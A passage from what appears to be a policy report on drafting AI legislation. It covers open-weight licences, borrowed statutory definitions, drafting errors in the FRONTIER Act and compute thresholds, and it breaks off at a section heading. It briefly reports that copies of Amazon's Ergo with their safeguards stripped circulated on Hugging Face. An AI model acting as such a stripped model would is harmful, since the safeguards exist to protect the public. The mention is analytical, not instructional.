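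The bill's definition of a critical safety incident also produces strange results for open models. It includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, and isn't limited to weights the developer has kept private. If a licence forbids removing a model's safeguards and someone removes them anyway, that is arguably an unauthorised modification. The developer might have 72 hours to report each such version it learns about, while a developer whose licence allowed any change would have nothing to report. Adding the phrase "nonpublic model weights", which the bill already uses in its section on safety frameworks, would solve the problem.

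#### Separating open-weight from open-source release

Dean Ball, a co-author of the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, separates the two kinds of release in a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It defines an open-weights release as making a model's parameters available for download. An open-source release must also include the associated code and training data, under a commonly recognised open-source licence. The draft is stricter on data than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it has no exception for data the developer can't share, so the hospital's diagnostic model could never qualify as an open-source release.

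The distinction would mainly guide courts when someone sues over harm involving AI. It wouldn't exempt anyone from the draft's safety duties. A court should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", which means the practical ability and legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may have that control, but a developer usually won't have it over a copy that a stranger downloaded and altered. The draft doesn't presume whether either developer is liable.

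Ball also limits the incident definition to "unreleased" weights, which avoids the FRONTIER Act's problem with unauthorised changes.

#### The state laws

SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act don't exempt open models. Their compute and revenue tests apply regardless of the licence or whether the weights are public, and the RAISE Act's academic exemption doesn't depend on publishing the weights.

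In practice, most open-weight models, very probably including Kimi K3, are too small for these laws to cover. Their developers may therefore feel exempt, but the laws would apply to them once they did a large enough training run.

### Three open-weight models of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo all have public weights, but each has its own licence instead of a standard open-source one. The table compares these licences with the two tests and includes Mistral Large 3 for contrast.

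| Model | Main restriction | EU licence condition | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Companies selling hosted access need a deal, if Kimi K3's terms still apply | Fails on those terms | Fails on those terms |
| Mistral Large 4 | Free use stops at selling model hosting | Fails | Fails |
| Ergo | Larger hosting companies need a separate contract, and a usage policy applies | Fails | Fails |
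| Mistral Large 3 | No comparable restriction | Passes | Fails on data information |

#### Ergo

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, finds the licence generous but not open source. Companies can use the model commercially, fine-tune it and sell modified versions. But a company that offers the model to others through a hosted service needs a separate contract if its total revenue, including affiliates, reaches $20 million over 12 months. This is very close to the Commission's example of a separate commercial licence for particular uses, so Ergo fails the EU test. It also fails the Open Source Initiative's test, because the larger hosting companies have to ask permission.

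Removing the hosting clause might not be enough for Ergo to pass. Its usage policy forbids deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards, which restricts how people can modify it. The EU guidelines accept some safety limits on how people *use* a model, but describe modification as an unrestricted right. Amazon could argue with some force that the ban on circumvention serves the same purpose as an acceptable limit on use, because a ban on designing weapons is easier to break once the safeguards are gone.

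The licence also forbids reconstructing the training data from the model. That may protect privacy and copyright, but it conflicts with the freedom to study how a system works, which the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

#### Mistral Large 4

Mistral calls its licence for Large 4 "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight". Cornelißen describes it as an adapted MIT licence (a short, permissive software licence) that is free until someone sells model hosting. Like the Ergo clause, the licence places a special condition on one commercial use, so it fails both tests.

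Large 3 had a standard open-source licence only ten months earlier, so a developer's past licences are a poor guide to the licence for its next model. The new licence doesn't affect the rights people already have in Large 3. A law should therefore classify each released version separately instead of treating a company as an "open-source developer".

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a custom licence named after the model. The licence for its predecessor, Kimi K3, let companies use the model internally for free but required a deal before they could sell it as a service, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. If K3.1 Pro has the same terms, it fails both tests for the same reason as the other two.

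Moonshot's older K2 licence is a closer case. It was the MIT licence with one extra condition, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The European Commission accepts attribution requirements but rejects restrictions that begin at a certain number of users. The K2 licence probably qualifies as open source, since a licence that required credit from everyone would be acceptable and this one requires it only from large products. Whether it qualifies matters more for K2 than for K3.1 Pro, because K2's estimated training compute is well below the systemic-risk threshold.

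#### Would a better licence make any difference?

All three newer models are probably too large for the EU exemption anyway. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, which probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If Moonshot trained the new model from K3's weights, its total would be higher.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, according to Cornelißen. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, as in the first example of training compute, together they would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in about 30 days and the American threshold in ten months.

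Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so its training would exceed the EU threshold after about 30 trillion tokens (10^25 / (6 × 5.5 × 10^10)). Kimi K2.5 was probably trained on about that much data. If Ergo was trained on less, whether Amazon could claim the exemption would depend on Ergo's licence.

### Whether to exempt open models

The research argument for an exemption is that outsiders can examine a downloaded model in ways that are rarely possible with a hosted one. They can look at its internal calculations, repeat an experiment years later and modify the model to see what changes. A company can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time, which may make earlier results impossible to check.

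Open weights also help companies that can't or don't want to depend on one supplier. Amazon (2026) cites customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. According to Cornelißen, Amazon's cloud service may send requests for Ergo to data centres anywhere in the world, and doesn't offer processing only within the EU. A hospital that must keep its data in Germany could still run Ergo on German servers, although it would need at least four of Nvidia's most powerful current chips.

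A small research group might reasonably decide not to publish a model if doing so required the same paperwork as a commercial launch. Developers of open models also can't monitor every downloaded copy or shut one down on a stranger's computer, so a law that required either would in effect ban open release.

The strongest argument against an exemption is that nobody can recall released weights. A developer can delete the original download page, but people who have copied the files can keep using and sharing them. A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act would therefore be much more effective at stopping a hosted service than an open-weight model.

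A licence is weak protection against someone who intends to cause harm. A day after Ergo's release, Cornelißen reported that versions without its safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face. Users of these versions were breaking the licence, but Amazon would have to identify them before it could act.

Some precautions can remain effective after a model is published if the developer builds them into the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. Someone could train the model on such data again, but that takes more effort than removing a refusal. What the developer does before release therefore matters most for an open model, and an exemption from testing at that stage would remove the last chance to find a problem while the developer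 can still keep the model private.

A loose definition would also reward companies for calling a restricted model open. If a law exempted any model that "the public can download", a company could publish the weights, forbid rivals to host them, reveal nothing about its data and still avoid the documentation that a fully closed competitor has to write. Customers would get some of the benefits of openness, but the company would keep much of its commercial advantage. Amazon and Mistral accurately describe their new models as open-weight, but companies would have more reason to stretch the term "open source" if a valuable exemption depended on it.

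These arguments concern different duties, so a law doesn't need to exempt open models from everything or nothing. Publication can replace documents that mostly repeat what the developer has already made public. Duties to monitor or shut down a model should apply only to copies the developer controls. Testing before release should apply to open and closed models alike, and perhaps be stricter for open ones. A drafter can do this by defining the two kinds of release separately:

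> "Open-weight release" means making a model's trained weights available for the public to download, under any terms. "Open-source model" means a model whose weights, training code and complete description of training data are publicly available without charge, under terms that allow anyone to use, study, modify and share them for any purpose, except a use listed in section X.

An "open-weight release" would trigger safety tests, so a developer couldn't avoid them by using a restrictive licence, and an "open-source model" would qualify for relief from paperwork. Section X should list only a few serious dangers, such as making weapons, so that a developer can't use it to exclude competitors. A legislature that cares mainly about competition could drop the requirements for code and data, as the EU did. It should then call the category "freely licensed open-weight models", because the category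 would include models that don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source".

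## Building on existing definitions

Drafters usually borrow an existing definition of "frontier model" or "open-source model", either by copying its words into the new act or through incorporation by reference, which means defining a term by pointing to another law. The FRONTIER Act does both. It copies most of California's definition of "foundation model" and defines "artificial intelligence" only by citing a section of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

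A bill can copy a definition from an existing law or refer to it. A copy is easier to read, and it stays the same when a legislature amends the original. A reference is shorter and makes the two laws consistent on the day the legislature votes. If the original is amended later, the laws stay consistent only if the reference covers amendments.

### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference adopts another law as it stands on a particular date, while a moving one follows later amendments. Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in 2027 and rewrites the 2020 act's definition of artificial intelligence in 2029. If the reference is fixed, the definition as it stood in 2027 still applies to frontier developers, although current editions of the US Code no longer print it. If the reference moves, the new definition applies to them, even if no one in Congress thought about frontier models when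 rewriting it.

The bill doesn't specify whether its reference is fixed or follows later amendments. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court described the usual rule for federal statutes. A reference to a specific statute adopts it as it stood when Congress passed the referring act, while a reference to a general subject, such as the law of foreign governments' immunity, follows that law as it develops. The FRONTIER Act cites a numbered section, so a court would probably treat the reference as fixed. California's courts start from a similar rule, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948). In EU drafting practice, by contrast, a reference from one act to another normally follows later amendments.

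Illinois's SB 315 raises the same uncertainty. It gives "artificial intelligence" the meaning used in the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. If that reference includes later amendments to the act, an amendment meant to help voice actors could also change a law about catastrophic risk.

State constitutions limit moving references. A legislature that adopts whatever Congress or another state decides next has arguably given away its power to make law, so courts in many states strike down such a clause or treat it as fixed. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), New York's highest court struck down a state law that gave force to industry codes approved under a federal statute. New York's constitution also bars an act from applying existing law without inserting it in the act. Courts have read that rule narrowly, but the state still amended its constitution to let its income tax follow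 future changes in federal tax law.

Congress has more freedom to adopt rules that another body may later change. A federal statute applies state criminal law on military bases and other federal land, including crimes the state creates later, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). Automatically adopting changes to an international organisation's definition would be riskier than adopting changes to state law, because no American legislature votes on the organisation's changes.

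A drafter can remove most of the doubt by naming the paragraph and the date:

> "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning given in section 5002(3) of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)), as in effect on January 1, 2027.

Replacing the last phrase with "as amended from time to time" would make the reference move, where the constitution allows it.

It also matters whether a law borrows a definition from a statute or from an executive order. A law that had taken its definition of "dual-use foundation model" from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 would have been left citing a rescinded order in January 2025, when President Trump revoked it. The statutory definition of artificial intelligence stayed in use. Three days after the rescission, Trump issued an order on AI policy that defined the term by citing 9401(3), the same paragraph Biden's order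 had cited, as the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* show.

### From the OECD to California

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a definition of "AI system" in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The first version described a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The revision allowed for implicit objectives, which a system may learn from its training data, and added "content" to the list of outputs after the arrival of generative AI.

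Legislatures copied both versions, with changes:

| Text | Term defined | Objectives | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | AI system | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Levels vary |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Artificial intelligence | Human-defined | Same three | Not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | AI system | Explicit or implicit | Adds content | Levels vary between systems |
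| EU AI Act, 2024 | AI system | Explicit or implicit | Same four, as examples | System must have some |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | AI system | Explicit or implicit | Same four, as examples | Not mentioned |
| SB 53, 2025 | AI model | Explicit or implicit | Any | "Varies in its level" |

Congress copied the OECD's 2019 version almost word for word in GovInfo's *§9401. Definitions* (2020). The FRONTIER Act would therefore use a definition in 2026 that the OECD replaced in 2023. The practical difference is probably small. A language model works by predicting the next word, so it makes "predictions" even if its output is a poem. An agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it still qualifies, because the definition requires only that a system *can* work towards human-defined objectives. The developer of an image generator has a slightly better argument that its product makes no predictions, recommendations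 or decisions, but the newer wording would prevent that argument.

The EU adopted the OECD's 2023 definition but made autonomy a requirement. The OECD's second sentence observes that AI systems differ in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The EU put both ideas into the definition itself, so that a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and *may* adapt. The autonomy requirement isn't demanding, but it helps exclude ordinary software, as does the requirement that a system infer how to produce its outputs.

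The OECD observes that some AI systems are more autonomous than others. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, applies this observation to a single system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Read literally, this excludes a model whose autonomy never changes, although courts are unlikely to accept that reading.

The more important change is that wording the OECD wrote to define an AI *system* now defines a *model*. In 2024, California used its version of the wording to define "artificial intelligence" across several state codes, and SB 53 then used that version to define an "artificial intelligence *model*". This does little harm in SB 53, where the compute threshold mostly determines which models the law covers. In a law with separate duties for models and systems, like the EU AI Act, defining models this way would make the two categories nearly identical.

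American drafters also have to choose between federal definitions. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces an older one, from the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, that includes systems "designed to think or act like a human" and sets of techniques that approximate a cognitive task. This definition focuses on resemblance to human thought, while the OECD's focuses on what the machine does. If a bill refers only to AI "as defined in federal law", a court would have to decide which definition applies.

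### From SB 53 to Albany, Springfield and Washington

California's definitions also draw on earlier ones. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed defining a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The final EU Act instead defines a "general-purpose AI model" and refers to "distinct" tasks. SB 53 uses the Parliament's wording almost unchanged, including "distinctive", which usually means characteristic rather than separate. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act repeat the word. A court would read it as "distinct", but the repetition shows how closely each drafter followed the last.

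New York's route was less direct, because the original RAISE Act had its own definitions and the March 2026 amendments replaced most of them with California's. Gluck finds the main definitions identical apart from New York's additions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois "closely tracks" both. The FRONTIER Act departs furthest from the original:

| Term | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
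|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Broad data, general output, many tasks | Same | Same | Must also be available or used in commerce |
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations, including "material modifications" | Same, with a link to New York | Same as SB 53 | Counts "substantial modification" instead |
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun training, and has used or "intends to use" enough compute | Same, except for academic research | Trains or begins training; no mention of intention | Has trained or begun training; no mention of intention |
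| Affiliate | Direct or indirect control | Same | Same | Control through an intermediary |
| Large developer | Revenue | Same | Same | Revenue and AI spending |
| Weapons help | Expert-level | Same | Same | Not publicly available |
| Loss of control | Reportable only after death or injury | Same | Same | Reportable without injury |

The last three rows reflect policy decisions that spending should count and that the government should hear about a loss of control before anyone gets hurt. The changes to "affiliate" and "foundation model" look accidental, since they narrow the bill for no obvious reason.

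The federal bill also borrowed duties. Its register of large developers resembles New York's, including the requirement to list everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer. Its audit clause closely follows Illinois's, including the developer's right to restrict an auditor's "note-taking". Borrowing from Illinois probably explains the bill's conflicting rules on whether the Commerce Department can see an unredacted audit report, because Illinois gives officials only a redacted copy.

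### What shared definitions gain

Law firms disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Crowell & Moring calls them "essentially a national framework", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the definitions are nearly uniform but the duties differ. A developer can mostly decide once whether the laws cover it, but it has 15 days to report most critical safety incidents in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

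Different state duties are much easier to manage when the states share definitions. A developer that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours meets all three states' deadlines, because the same events count as incidents in each state. If each state defined an incident differently, the developer would have to classify every event three times, and meeting the strictest deadline wouldn't be enough to comply.

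Shared wording also lets courts learn from one another. If a California court decides what "control" of an affiliate means, an Illinois court can adopt its reasoning but doesn't have to, so the same words may eventually mean different things in different states.

#### Equivalence clauses

SB 315 lets a developer comply with Illinois law by complying with an equivalent federal rule. Under section 17, the state's emergency management agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets these conditions:

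- Its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
- Its approach to assessing, detecting or reducing catastrophic risk is substantially equivalent.
- It requires large frontier developers to have comparable independent audits.

The federal rule doesn't have to provide for reports to Illinois. A developer that wants to use the rule declares this to the agency, and Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Breaking the designated rule then violates Illinois law, so the developer can't use the clause to escape state enforcement. SB 53 has a similar clause that covers only incident reporting.

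Section 17 works best when state and federal definitions match. Consider the invented cloud firm from the comparison of company tests. Illinois classifies it as a large frontier developer and requires an annual audit, but the firm spends too little on AI to be "large" under the FRONTIER Act, which would require no audit. The agency would have to decide whether a federal law that exempts some of Illinois's large developers is "substantially equivalent". If it said yes, the firm could argue that complying with the federal act meant complying with Illinois's. The phrase "to the extent" gives the state a good reply, since the firm would have met no federal audit standard, but section 17 should say so directly:

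> A designated federal rule replaces a duty under this Act only for a developer that is subject to a corresponding duty under the federal rule.

The clause might never apply to the FRONTIER Act, because developers would not need to prove equivalence if Congress displaced Illinois's duties. Section 17 matters more for federal regulations or guidance that leave state law in force.

#### Definitions in federal preemption

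Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Shared definitions can make its limits clearer, because Congress can describe what it is preempting in terms the states already use. An earlier and broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had a section on "federalization" of state laws that regulate "artificial intelligence model development". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this preemption would last three years. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as part of the same framework. That act sets no time limit on preemption but covers only transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

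The bill's preemption section, section 9, departs from its main definitions. The federal duties apply to frontier developers, but section 9 restricts state rules for any "artificial intelligence developer", which includes anyone who trains or owns an AI model of any size. The parts of section 9 on transparency and auditing, however, cover only "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as coming from a frontier model. Section 9 therefore might not preempt the reports that Michigan's bill would require from developers below 10^26 operations.

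Incident reporting has no such limit. Section 9 covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and refers to "catastrophic harm", which the bill doesn't define. Suppose a state required reports when thieves copy the weights of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require a report because the model is too small, but it would probably still prevent the state from requiring one. Replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" throughout section 9 would limit preemption to the models that the Act regulates.

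The section also prohibits state laws only if they impose "new" obligations. That could mean obligations created after the federal act or obligations that go beyond it. Under the first reading, SB 53 would survive because it is already in force. But the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53 as a target, so the sponsors evidently don't intend that reading. Courts often hesitate to displace state law when the text is unclear, and they give little weight to a summary from a sponsor's office. The bill should either name the kinds of existing state law it displaces or delete "new".

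The word "deployer" is also ambiguous. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act lets states regulate the use of AI by "deployers", and doesn't treat a company that is "solely a deployer" as a developer. In the EU AI Act and Colorado's, a deployer is an organisation that *uses* an AI system, such as a hospital. But the FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, as OpenAI does when it releases one. The drafters presumably meant organisations that use AI, and the wording "an entity that only uses a model developed by another" would make this clear.

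### What they cost

Laws that share a definition also share its mistakes. Illinois copied New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement, including the undefined term "large frontier model". The FRONTIER Act corrects the error by applying its own penalty to a "large frontier developer", and raises the amount tenfold, to $10,000 a day. To correct it in state law, New York and Illinois would each need to pass an amendment, or at least have an agency issue careful guidance.

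A definition that works for one duty can fail for another. SB 53's definitions mainly determine what developers must publish, so a definition that is slightly too broad or too narrow does little harm. The FRONTIER Act applies many of the same definitions to a system of licensed assessors and a power to suspend models, where a violation can cost $10 million a day and a wilful one can lead to prison.

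The definition of "deploy" illustrates the problem. The FRONTIER Act copies SB 53's exclusion for sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation, which makes sense for a duty to publish reports. But if the Secretary of Commerce suspended "deployment" of a model that can design pathogens, the definition, read literally, would still let the developer give the model to 10,000 people in a public test, provided that the main purpose was evaluation. The Secretary could prevent this by also suspending development and internal use, or by describing the banned access in detail, but only after noticing the exception. Using a separate term for the suspension power, such as "provide access", would avoid this problem.

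The bill's sponsors wrote new language for one part of that power. An emergency order automatically covers modified versions of a suspended model, including merged and quantized ones. It also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, however little compute the training takes. The ordinary definition of "frontier model" would miss most distilled models, so reusing it would have left an obvious way around an order. An order still binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so an unrelated company that distilled the model without knowing of the order could carry on.

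A shared definition is still useful when some provisions need a different one. A drafter can keep the common definition of "frontier model" for reports and audits and write a special rule for a drastic power, as section 8 does for derived models. The special rule should use its own term, so that readers don't assume it means the same as the shared one.

### Checking borrowed text: the FRONTIER Act

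The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, is useful to study because it draws on several sources and readers can see where it joins them. Most of the faults below are easy to correct, and a court would probably work around them, but several affect terms on which the whole bill depends.

#### A reference with nothing at the other end

The bill gives "artificial intelligence model" the meaning in 15 U.S.C. 9401. Together, CustomsMobile's *§ 9401. Definitions* and FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* show that the section defines eleven terms, from "advisory committee" to "machine learning", but not "artificial intelligence model". This gap also affects two other definitions, because "foundation model" means a certain kind of artificial intelligence model and "frontier model" means a certain kind of foundation model.

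A court could fill the gap by giving the term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence", but the federal definition fits a model badly because it treats a model as one part of a system. It describes AI systems that turn what they perceive into models and then use "model inference" to formulate options for information or action.

Executive Order 14110 offered a better definition of an AI model: a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. The order is no longer in effect, so a drafter should copy the wording rather than cite it. SB 315 also needs this definition, because it defines "artificial intelligence" but not "artificial intelligence model".

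#### Letters for numbers

The U.S. House of Representatives text numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to some of them by letter. The definition of "frontier developer" has a broken reference to "subsection (l)", and the rulemaking section uses letters from (k) to (v). Each letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of the definition it refers to, so the definitions were presumably lettered in an earlier draft. SB 53 letters its definitions, and its definition of a frontier developer has a similar cross-reference to "technical specifications".

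The pattern makes the intended meaning clear for now, but an amendment could break it. If the committee added the missing definition of "artificial intelligence model" as a new paragraph 4, "frontier model" would move from paragraph 12 to 13, and "frontier developer" would become the twelfth definition. The reference to (l) in the definition of "frontier developer" would then point to that same definition.

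Illinois avoids this problem by citing "the definition of 'frontier model'" by name. A name stays correct however many definitions a committee adds.

The rulemaking section has another doubtful reference. When changing the thresholds, the regulator must consider the effect on companies "subject to sections 5 and 6". Section 5 contains the duties of very large developers, but section 6 only says that higher tiers must also meet the lower tiers' duties. The transparency and audit duties are in section 4, so the drafters probably meant sections 4 and 5.

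Such errors do appear in enacted law. *Section 9411 National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* is in the same chapter of the US Code as the definition of artificial intelligence, and an editors' note there says that one of the section's citations "probably should have been" to a section of the National Security Act.

#### The directly owned subsidiary

The state laws count companies under common control as affiliates, whether they are controlled "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act splits this phrase into a list and omits "directly", so each of its three kinds of affiliate requires an intermediary.

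Suppose a retailer with $60 billion in annual revenue directly owns an AI laboratory that, over three years, earns $20 million and spends $4 billion on development. Under the bill's wording, the two aren't affiliates because there is no intermediary company between them, so the laboratory's own revenue puts it in the lowest tier. If the retailer owned the laboratory through a holding company, the two would be affiliates, and their combined revenue would put the laboratory in the "large" tier, which requires a safety framework and an annual audit.

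The same definition determines who must obey an emergency order, which binds a developer's affiliates. Restoring "directly or indirectly" would fix both.

#### Phrases that no longer fit

The bill requires a foundation model to be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" to show that Congress has power over the subject. A model still in training is neither available nor in use, so, read literally, it isn't yet a foundation model and can't be a frontier model. That conflicts with the definition of "frontier developer", which includes a company that has only begun training, and with the power to suspend a model's development. The phrase is unnecessary here because a frontier developer must already operate in interstate or foreign commerce.

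In the compute count, the bill replaces SB 53's "material modifications" with "substantial modification", apparently for a similar reason. SB 53 leaves its term undefined, but the federal drafters defined "material modification" as a change to a company's safety *framework*, so they could no longer use it for a change to a model. They used their other defined term instead, although it doesn't fit a count of training compute.

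Another mismatch affects the lightest tier. The FRONTIER Act merges California's two lists of what a transparency report must contain, so even the smallest frontier developers must report their risk assessments. But this requirement covers only assessments carried out "pursuant to the frontier AI framework", and only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer could therefore publish a report with no risk assessment and say it had none to disclose. If the sponsors want smaller developers to assess risks, they should require the assessment itself.

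#### A number to check at the source

One version of the bill in the file on Trahan's website gives the compute threshold as "10✖26". Read as multiplication, that is 260 operations, which would cover practically every model ever trained. Another version in the same file has 10^26, and the sponsors' summary has 10²⁶, so the odd symbol may have come from converting the file. Checking the official print would show whether it is a drafting error. Superscripts are also easy to lose. Copying the engrossed text of SB 315, for example, can produce "1026 integer or floating-point operations". Writing "10^26 (one hundred septillion)" would keep the number clear in both cases.

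#### A short checklist

- Look up every definition the text cites, and make sure that it contains the exact term.
- State whether each reference to another law is fixed or follows amendments.
- Refer to definitions by name, not by number or letter.
- Compare the borrowed text with its source line by line, and write down a reason for each difference.
- Put the full definition in place of the term wherever it appears, including in the penalties and the preemption section.
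- Try the simplest real cases, such as a parent that directly owns a subsidiary or a model halfway through training.
- Write important numbers in words as well as figures, and check them in the official print.

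## Keeping a definition current

A definition with no drafting errors can still cover the wrong models three years after it becomes law. The legislature therefore has to decide in advance who can change it, in which direction and how quickly. The United States has already faced this problem once, with a legal threshold measured in computer operations.

### The supercomputer precedent

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China, because the machines could help design weapons. The rules defined powerful computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

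Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold, so the government kept raising it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report from Congress's audit office, counts five revisions between 1993 and August 2000. In 1996 a civilian buyer in China could import a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The August 2000 revision set the limit at 28,000, and in January 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the President announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000, about 27 times the 1996 limit.

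Officials chose the numbers mainly based on what was about to go on sale. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit just above it. Congress had tried to make them consider the danger as well, through a 1997 law that required the President to report on every militarily significant use of the computers that each change would free from licensing. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known uses, but the new limit still took effect.

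MTOPS then failed as a measure of performance. It depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory, so the law could treat two computers with the same real performance differently. Buyers could also link many unlicensed computers into a cluster. Some clusters reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, and changing the limit for single machines could not have dealt with them. Government and industry experts told GAO that the measure was "outdated and invalid".

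Replacing the old measure took years. GAO recommended convening an expert panel, but the Commerce and Defense Departments thought this unnecessary. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a panel agreed on a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, in 2004. By the time GAO published *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the controls used a new unit, the weighted teraflop.

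Training compute could fail in a similar way. Distillation and long reasoning both produce capability that a model's training total doesn't show, much as clustering produced speed that no single machine had. The power to change a threshold doesn't help if the law uses the wrong measure. An AI threshold aimed at a fixed danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, whereas the export threshold only ever needed to rise, because the government had given up on controlling computers that anyone could buy.

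### Who can change the definition

The table runs roughly from the least flexible method to the most flexible.

| Law or bill | Who makes the change | Can the threshold fall? | Can another measure replace compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature, with a department's advice | Yes | Yes |
| S. 2938 | Congress, on a department's proposal | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | An official, by regulation | No | No |
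| SB 1047 | An agency, by regulation | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes | It can add benchmarks |
| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency | Yes | It uses capability already |

#### Advice and proposals

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature acted on them during 2027, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, because ordinary California statutes take effect the following January. A two-thirds vote in both houses can make a statute effective immediately. The department must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53, so a poor federal definition could influence California's even if Congress left the state law in force.

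S. 2938, Senator Hawley's bill on testing advanced AI systems, goes slightly further. The Energy Department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress voted for it. Congress would therefore have a finished text to consider instead of general advice. But the bill gives Congress no reason to hurry, so a drafter using this method should guarantee a vote by a fixed date to prevent a committee chair from killing a proposal by ignoring it.

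Both methods keep the decision with elected legislators, but the definition doesn't change when they are busy or divided, as Congress usually is.

#### A power that only goes up

Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not reduce them.

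At the rates in Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains, training would become ten times as efficient in 17 months to just under four years. The table shows what would happen to three models after that tenfold gain if the Under Secretary left the threshold unchanged or raised it fivefold.

| Model | Training compute | Threshold of 10^26 | Threshold of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
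| Later model, equally capable | 1.2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Later model, far more capable | 1.2 × 10^27 | Covered | Covered |

The law would cover the second model again only if the threshold were about 10^25, and the Under Secretary couldn't adopt that threshold. Raising the threshold would treat the two equally dangerous models alike, but only by exempting the first one too.

The bill's criteria conflict with this limit. The Under Secretary must set the threshold at the level that best includes the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a threshold. The Under Secretary could therefore conclude that the threshold should be 10^25 and be unable to set it there. The review the bill requires every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted, so the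 Under Secretary wouldn't even have to publish that conclusion.

The bill also delays any change for at least 180 days after the final regulation appears. Because a change can only remove duties, companies don't need this time to prepare. The delay just makes them keep complying with rules that the regulator has decided they don't need.

It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could correct an increase that went too far. Suppose a regulation raised the threshold to 10^27 and a later one lowered it to 5 × 10^26. The second number would still be an increase over the 10^26 "specified" in the act, so the text probably allows it. A developer that had planned around 10^27 would argue that the power to increase the threshold doesn't include the power to lower it. The bill should settle this explicitly.

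The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and there is a serious case for making that power one-way. It assures companies below 10^26 operations that only Congress could bring them under a law with penalties of $1 million a day. But a minimum threshold would give most small developers the same assurance. If the agency could never lower the threshold below 10^25, a start-up using 10^24 operations would still be outside the law, and the regulator could still cover the second model in the table.

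#### A power to set the number

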